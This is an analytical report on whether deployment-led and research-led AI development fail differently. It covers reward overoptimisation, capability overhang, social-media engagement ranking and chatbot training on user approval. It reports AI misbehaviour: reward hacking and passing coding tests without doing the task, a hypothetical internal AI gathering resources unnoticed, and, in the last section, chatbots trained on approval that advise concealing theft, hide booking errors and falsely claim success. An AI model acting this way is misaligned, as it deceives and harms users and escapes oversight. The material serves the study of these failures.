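# Do deployment-led and research-led AI development fail in different ways?

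## Two ways of building AI and the failures expected of each

Deployment-led development releases AI products quickly and improves them using users' behaviour and feedback. Research-led development aims first for new capabilities, and release comes late, stays limited or never happens. The distinction matters for safety if each approach tends to fail in its own way. Critics of deployment-led development tend to point to chatbots that flatter their users, while critics of research-led development tend to point to very capable systems that nobody outside the company has tested.

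Deployment-led and research-led developers differ in three ways that an outsider can observe: where the training signal comes from, how soon the public gets the system, and what earns the developer money or prestige. A deployment-led developer takes much of its training signal (the information used to determine which outputs training favours) from users' ratings, clicks or return visits. It releases early and often, and its success depends on people using the product. The analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), said that 90% or more of OpenAI's users pay nothing. Evans thought the company was moving into advertising partly to give those users its expensive models and so increase their engagement, meaning their measured use of the product.

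A research-led developer gets its feedback from tests with checkable answers and from researchers' judgement. It relies on investors and a reputation for breakthroughs to sustain it until it releases a product. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with a single planned product, a safe AI far beyond human ability. By late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion but had not shown a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Even this company is not purely research-led, since Sutskever told a podcast that the release would be gradual "even in the straight shot scenario", as Marketing AI Institute reported.

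Most developers fall somewhere between these two approaches, but OpenAI combines both. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out its principle of iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can adjust in small steps. OpenAI once expected general AI to arrive in one jump, so it treated each early system with outsized caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in use. Yet OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Tests before deployment had missed those failures, and OpenAI paused access.

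Developers do not always choose when to release a model. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess it. Companies that release quickly also use their models internally first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used inside their companies before the public got them. The labels "deployment-led" and "research-led" therefore fit a particular model at a particular stage better than a company.

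### Where users and tests enter training

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and other material and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish as an assistant.

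Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The developer first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and the developer rates them with a set of reward signals. The developer then updates the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI uses many signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes the resulting model.

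Much depends on who or what rates the answers. In one common method, hired annotators compare answers according to written guidelines. Since they cannot rate every answer in a long training run, the developer trains a second network, a reward model, to predict their ratings. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly, and the test score becomes the reward. A third option is to use feedback from the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets such a reaction, but they argued for using them because annotators following guidelines do not represent ordinary users well, whose goals and values differ.

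Users and tests influence the product again after training, when the developer decides which version to release. OpenAI runs new candidates through sets of test questions and then through an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares results such as thumbs-up rates and usage patterns. A company that never trains on thumbs-up ratings can therefore still shift its product towards what users approve of, by trying several versions and keeping the one people liked best.

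### Goodhart's law

A thumbs-up and a test score are both proxy measures, meaning they stand in for the developer's goal, which nobody can measure directly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary indicators lost their link with inflation once central banks adopted them as targets. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

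*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an everyday example from England's hospitals. In the 2000s the health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff, keeping patients queuing in ambulances, and parking stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. A short recorded wait had been decent evidence of a well-run department until the targets gave hospitals a reason to shorten it by easier means than treating people sooner.

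Machine learning is prone to this problem because training consists of increasing a numerical score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the problem grows with more optimisation. Because human ratings are expensive, the study used one large reward model to stand in for the true goal and trained smaller reward models as imperfect copies of it. When language models were optimised against the copies, the copies' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

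The simplest of their formulas covers "best-of-n" selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the winner. Let d be a measure of how far the selected answers have drifted from the original model's (the square root of a standard statistical distance). The true score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α stands for the early gain and β for the growing cost of trusting the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more rating data softened the decline. A penalty for straying from the original model, a common safeguard, only had the effect of stopping early, though Gao and his co-authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer who watches only the proxy would not see the peak go by.

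The true goal in that study was a model, so the curve shows how the mechanism works but cannot measure how much real users lose. Han and colleagues saw the mechanism in a product. Training on Love reactions raised them by up to 28% in live tests, and when the researchers optimized hard for these reactions, the model began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In this report, engagement hacking means using flattery or provocation to raise a score based on users' approval or attention. Social networks had the same problem years earlier, when they ranked posts by engagement. Goodhart's law also applies to scores that don't come from users. For example, a model that trains on coding tests can learn to pass them without doing the task as intended.

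### Three meanings of capability overhang

The failure people most often fear from research-led work is a sudden jump in what AI can do. The accumulated ability behind such a jump is usually called capability overhang. People use the term for three different things.

The first sense is ability that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, used the term this way in March 2023, when he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of GPT-4's abilities at release, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuse (quoted in Willison, 2023). In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed cheap additions to finished models, such as better prompts or the use of a web browser, and roughly estimated how much extra training computation would have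 produced the same improvement. For most of the additions, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty. Fine-tuning for them typically cost under 1% of the original training.

People disagree about how much of this hidden ability remains. The online essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies rush to the next model before they understand the current one, so a model may be well past a danger threshold by the time a test detects it. One reply, written around the time of GPT-5, argued that the gap between what models can do and what they are seen to do had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much more of their ability. That reply assumes that reinforcement learning mostly uncovers ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*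 (2026) argues that the name of a training method is not enough to tell whether it uncovers ability or creates it, and that one has to check whether the method made existing behaviour more reliable or extended what the model could do.

Hidden ability in one generation of models can be a warning about the next. Clark said in April 2026 that Anthropic had to coax cybersecurity skills out of earlier models, and so expected its next very large one, Mythos, to have them as standard (Washington Technology, *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026). The term "capability overhang" also has a looser commercial sense, which is more about customers than danger. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them.

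The second meaning of overhang is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. But a model can matter here even if it is public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "unreleased" models from "internally deployed" ones, which do privileged work such as AI research inside the company, whether or not customers can also use them.

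The third meaning concerns computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software, so many more systems would very soon follow the first. Others mean spare capacity for training, which would let the largest training runs grow quickly. The discussion under *Taboo compute overhang* includes both uses. Some have concluded that AI should advance as fast as possible so that no spare capacity builds up. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* calls that suicidal, arguing that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

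These meanings should be kept separate because release affects each differently. Releasing a model to millions of people is a good way to discover what it can do, though outsiders may discover it before the developer does. Release also narrows the gap between internal and public models, which is the core of the argument that holding models back leads to a shock later. It does not reduce the world's stock of chips, and may well increase it by creating demand.

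### The predictions and their rivals

If the way AI is developed affects how it fails, deployment-led failures should be widespread, usually mild, publicly visible and reversible. They should be widespread because one update reaches every user, and mild because a public product normally runs behind filters and with few permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, outside researchers, the press and competitors as the channels that make them visible. They should be reversible because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restore the old version, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are available for download.

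Research-led failures should be rarer, hidden, sudden and severe. Fewer people use an internal model, so it has fewer chances to fail, but those people often use versions with the refusals removed. Kwon and Casper add that such a system may be able to change code or launch training runs, and that outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical worst case in which a company unknowingly hands its AI research to a system that pursues its own goals and gathers resources without anyone noticing. It is hard to test whether research-led failures follow this pattern, because few would be known whether they were hidden or hardly ever happened.

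One rival explanation is that failures depend on the training signal. On this view, training on approval produces flattery and training on test scores produces cheating, regardless of who the developer is or when it releases models, if ever. Gao and colleagues produced their rise and fall in a laboratory with no users. The source of the signal is one of the three features that define the ways of working, so this explanation implies that the other two, release timing and income, have no direct effect. They might still matter indirectly, since a company whose income depends on engagement has more reason to train on it. If two developers used the same signal but had opposite release habits, and their models failed in the same way, the signal would be the better explanation.

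The other, simpler rival explanation is that failures come from weak checks and haste. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. A race to be first in the laboratory can do this as well as a race to launch. If this explanation is right, it would matter little whether deployment or research leads development, and we should find a missing test, a shortened review or an overruled warning before failures in either setting.

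## Facebook, YouTube and X: ranking by engagement

Social networks were adjusting their products to users' behaviour years before anyone trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, so they offer the longest record of deployment-led development and its problems. Their recommender systems select and order the posts or videos each person sees. Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all built theirs around engagement. Researchers have also run large randomised experiments on social networks, which make it possible to investigate how much of the trouble ranking causes.

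### How a recommender scores a post

A recommender first gathers candidates. On a social network these are recent posts from the accounts a person follows, usually with some from accounts they don't. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this particular person is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

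score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the number of points the company gives that action.

The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights. If it gives high weights to the wrong actions, the feed can fill up with things people dislike even when the predictions are perfectly accurate. Surveys and the "Do not recommend" button provide better evidence of what people want, but few users respond to them, while everyone who scrolls produces data on clicks and pauses. For that reason, as Milli and her co-authors note, engagement remains the main target for ranking.

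### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would predict which posts people would interact with each other about and rank those higher. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it, and cited research that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found a second motive in the company's memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

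Under the new points system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It valued reactions, which could express anger, above likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

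The table applies these weights, without the multipliers, to two imaginary posts that Facebook could show to the same 1,000 people. The response rates are invented.

| Action | Points each | Puppy photo: people | Puppy photo: points | Provocative post: people | Provocative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
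| Significant comment | 30 | 5 | 150 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | 147 | 380 | 110 | 1,180 |

The photo gets four times as many likes and more responses overall, but the provocative post scores three times as high because 30 people argued in the comments. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher that depended on Facebook for much of its traffic, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. He cited a list about things white people say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarrelling about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have scored as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

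Facebook's own staff had reached similar conclusions. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed users repeatedly, and many said their feeds had got worse. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Even earlier, a staff member had warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Inverse, drawing on the Washington Post.

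The change had worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The formula also benefited some users by ranking posts from close friends higher, which they found more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but it ranked arguments higher as well.

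Facebook took years to undo part of this. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Later work focused on "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this factor for civic and health topics helped cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team responsible, then proposed extending it to other topics. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was willing to test this, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, after user surveys and criticism over the riot at the US Capitol, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political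 posts.

Facebook had also cut the value of emoji reactions to between zero and two points by September 2020, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. This would have made little difference in the example above. If the angry reactions to the provocative post earned nothing and the fond ones to the puppy earned two points each, the scores would be 980 and 320. That is still about three to one, because most of the provocative post's points come from comments. The example is only a rough guide to the real system, because Facebook adjusted its formula constantly and the documents that Gizmodo later published give a fragmented picture of it.

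The evidence from inside Facebook is mostly complaints and memos. BuzzFeed had reason to blame the algorithm because its traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own nastiness. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise came in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, when tempers would have risen anyway. Facebook's spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The company's own tests of downstream MSI are better evidence because Facebook changed one part of the formula and saw less false content spread.

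The case only partly fits the expectation that deployment-led failures will be public and easy to reverse. Users could see that their feeds were angrier, but outsiders didn't learn what staff knew about the cause until internal documents leaked in 2021. Reversing the change was technically easy because it only required editing some numbers. It took so long because the same numbers that caused the harm also kept Facebook's main measure of its own success high.

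### YouTube's successive targets

YouTube changed its target more than once. It originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, reasoning that people stop watching a video that doesn't match its title.

Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, described the method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). One neural network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and another scores those. The scoring network learns from past occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. Occasions that led to a click are weighted by how long the person watched, so the network's output approximates the expected watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. Twenty people click on the first and watch for 30 seconds, an average of six seconds per showing.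 Only eight click on the second, but they watch for five minutes, an average of 24 seconds per showing. The second video therefore ranks higher by watch time, although the first would rank higher by clicks.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people can spend an evening on videos they later wish they had skipped. YouTube therefore began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, the company's head of engineering for recommendations, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time". Few people fill in the survey, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. This prediction is also a proxy for what viewers want, but a closer one than session length.

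In January 2019 YouTube also began recommending less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site and subscribers could still find them. By that December the company reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The figure is YouTube's own and depends on its definition of borderline. To make the change, YouTube had human evaluators judge the content, trained software on their judgements, and then overrode the ranking. It could not have arrived at this method by refining its engagement target.

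### Why people can use a product more and gain less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how engagement misleads even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

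In the model, each user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item, such as a post or video, and gives up W, the value of whatever else it could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self goes on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self would prefer. The model's term for p is "moreishness", as in food that is hard to stop eating.

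A visit then has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings nothing. The expected benefit S and the expected length T of a visit are therefore

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

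The reflective self can foresee all this, so if S would be negative it does not visit at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items and gains 10 units of benefit. If the company finds content with p = 0.8, the visit grows to 14 items but the benefit falls to 6. At p = 0.9, the user looks at 19 items and gains only 1 unit. Just above p = 0.91, the benefit turns negative and the user quits altogether. The company would see engagement nearly double and then drop to zero, much as when a heavy user suddenly announces that they are deleting their account.

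The company could also have lengthened visits by making content that holds the reflective self's interest longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.95, the user looks at 20 items and gains 20. With q = 0.9 and p just under 0.91, the user also looks at about 20 items but gains almost nothing. Both changes would do equally well in an A/B test that compares only session lengths.

Moreish content is often also more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit rises until about p = 0.68, where visits last around 12 items. Visits are longest at about p = 0.95, at nearly 30 items, but by then the benefit has fallen to zero. Gao and his co-authors found the same rise and fall with reward models.

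The model treats the reflective self's wishes as what the person really wants, which is contestable. It also leaves out addiction in the full sense, where past use changes how much a person needs later. And it shows only that engagement and benefit can diverge, not how often they do. Measuring that requires asking users what they think of the posts that engagement ranking picks for them.

### What Twitter's ranking picked

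Milli and her co-authors did this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing the feed. They said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

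The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary), and the difference was 0.75 for political tweets. The ranked feed also contained more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. It made readers slightly happier too, so it amplified emotion generally, but anger most.

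When asked what they wanted to see, participants preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for politics, this is close to the situation in Kleinberg's model, because people spent longer with a feed whose political posts they valued less.

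Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only 20 or so tweets per person to re-sort, so a company with millions to choose from might do better. The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment.

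### Do the feeds change people?

An angrier feed might still have no lasting effect on the people who read it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, during the 2020 US election. They worked with Meta to move a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

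People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both sites. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content as before but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, according to Iyer's (2023) summary, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Their political attitudes, including affective polarization (how much people dislike supporters of the opposing party), did not detectably change. Other studies from the same project also found no effect on polarization from removing reshared posts or cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

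Three months may be too short to shift political attitudes, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

A more specific objection is that the control group's ranked feed changed partway through the study. After the November 2020 election, Facebook introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, and Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced the misinformation in that feed. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources better than a chronological feed does. The objection is strong against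 that finding and weaker against the result on attitudes. Even there, less misinformation in the ranked feed would have left a smaller difference for the experiment to detect.

Later researchers worked without the companies' cooperation, using browser extensions that reorder a person's feed as it loads. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. After three days with a normal feed, the extension spent a week moving those posts far down some participants' feeds and adding extra ones to others'.

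People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts with roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan dislike. Northeastern University reports effects of about two points in each direction for the version that *Science* published in 2025. Reducing hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the end of the week. Engagement, including time on the site and the rate of likes and reshares, did not change significantly.

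That last result suggests that companies may not always have to choose between a calmer feed and a profitable one. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off over a longer period, six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings for Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added reliable news.

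Taken together, the new rankings reduced polarization slightly, narrowing the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the sites, and their well-being did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

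*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared a company's own ranking with no ranking, which neither of the experiments above did. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, chosen at random, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed polarization.

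The researchers favour the explanation that people start following accounts the ranked feed shows them, and keep following them after they leave it. Among people who had tried the ranked feed, even the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found nothing. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so turning the ranking off would have been too late to undo its effect. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and those differences might explain some of the asymmetry.

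It is also unclear how much of the conservative shift is due to ranking by engagement. X's owner can adjust the ranking for other reasons, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that its effects depend on his preferences. But they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Users' own demand

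A common defence of recommenders is that they give people what they were already looking for. The case is strongest for YouTube, despite critics' long-standing claim that its recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extremist videos. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few watched far-right videos, and those who did often arrived from other websites or searches, and read similar material elsewhere. The study found no sign that recommendations were systematically leading people to these videos.

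Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed this up in 2024 with *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, which used automated accounts that first copied a real user's viewing. One account then continued to watch what the user had watched, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users chose, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. Users' own choices therefore contributed more to partisan viewing than the recommendations did. But the tests took place after YouTube cut back recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, so they provide little evidence about the recommender that critics originally attacked.

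The defence works less well for Twitter. Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed was angrier than tweets from accounts people had already chosen to follow, and angrier than a feed built from users' stated preferences. Demand alone should not produce political tweets that people say they would rather not see. One could reply that people misjudge their own tastes, and that the time they spend scrolling is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Kleinberg's model challenges that inference, but engagement data can't settle the disagreement because both sides predict the same long sessions.

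If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the ranking also affects whom people choose to follow. Studies that treat follows and subscriptions as free choices will therefore tend to underestimate the recommender's effect, because they count a person who followed an activist on X's recommendation as someone who wants activist content. This criticism applies less to Hosseinmardi's evidence that people arrive at extremist videos from outside YouTube, since YouTube does not control those other sites.

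### The trials over addictive design

American courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for products that are hard to stop using. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. The verdict came one day after a verdict in a separate case in New Mexico.

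MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that the companies caused harm by designing their services to be addictive. The focus on design matters because US law shields internet companies from most claims over what their users post, so a plaintiff has a better chance by blaming something the company built. A ranked feed is hard to classify because it is both a piece of engineering and a selection of other people's speech. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) accuses Meta of putting growth ahead of safety but still warns readers against simply celebrating the verdicts.

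The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June 2026, and both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Another trial against Meta opened in August, with as much as $1 trillion in damages at stake, according to Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026). The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one person, whereas the feed experiments described here measure average effects. None of them could rule out that a feed seriously harms a few people while having no detectable effect on most.

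### Signal, income or haste

Facebook had a team for content quality, it surveyed users within months of the change, and its researchers wrote down what was going wrong, so weak checks and haste do not explain its failure well. The training signal better explains the kind of failure that occurred, because Facebook rewarded comments and got posts that made people comment. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that a company with no profit motive could make the same sort of mistake if it took behaviour as a guide to what people want.

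Facebook's source of income helps explain why the failure lasted. The company earned nearly all its revenue from advertisements shown to people who kept coming back, and Zuckerberg would not accept a fix that reduced engagement much. The experiments by Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues suggest that he may have overestimated how much engagement would fall, at least for modest changes. YouTube also relied on advertising and still limited borderline videos in 2019, so this kind of income does not make correction impossible.

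There is good evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a site longer, and that on Twitter it selected angrier political posts than users wanted. The effect on people's attitudes is much less certain. The experiments may be unable to settle it, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people on a network where publishers and parties have already learned what the ranking rewards. If a Polish party has switched to 80% negative posts, those posts will appear in the chronological feed too, so comparing it with the ranked feed misses that part of the harm.

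## Experiments that train chatbots on user approval

Chatbots are easier than social networks to study from the beginning, because researchers can take a model that behaves well, train it on user approval, and compare its replies before and after.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Language models played all the users, and the chatbot was small. Most of the work used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights and some safety training, and in three of the four settings the same model played the users who rated it. The experiment can therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in real products.

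### Four simulated settings

In the therapy setting, users described struggling with something like drinking, gambling or theft, and wanted to hear that giving in was fine. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online bingo. If the chatbot persuaded them to try it, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their views, which ranged from socialist to alt-right.

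Training went in rounds. The chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot's weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. This method can use ratings of single replies, which companies collect from users for free, whereas many training methods need people to compare two answers to the same question. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. A company that kept retraining its product on users' ratings and releasing the result would be doing much the same.

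Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. The booking chatbot stopped mentioning errors, and sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through or questioned whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. The political chatbot often agreed with users even before training, and later endorsed extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful after the same training.

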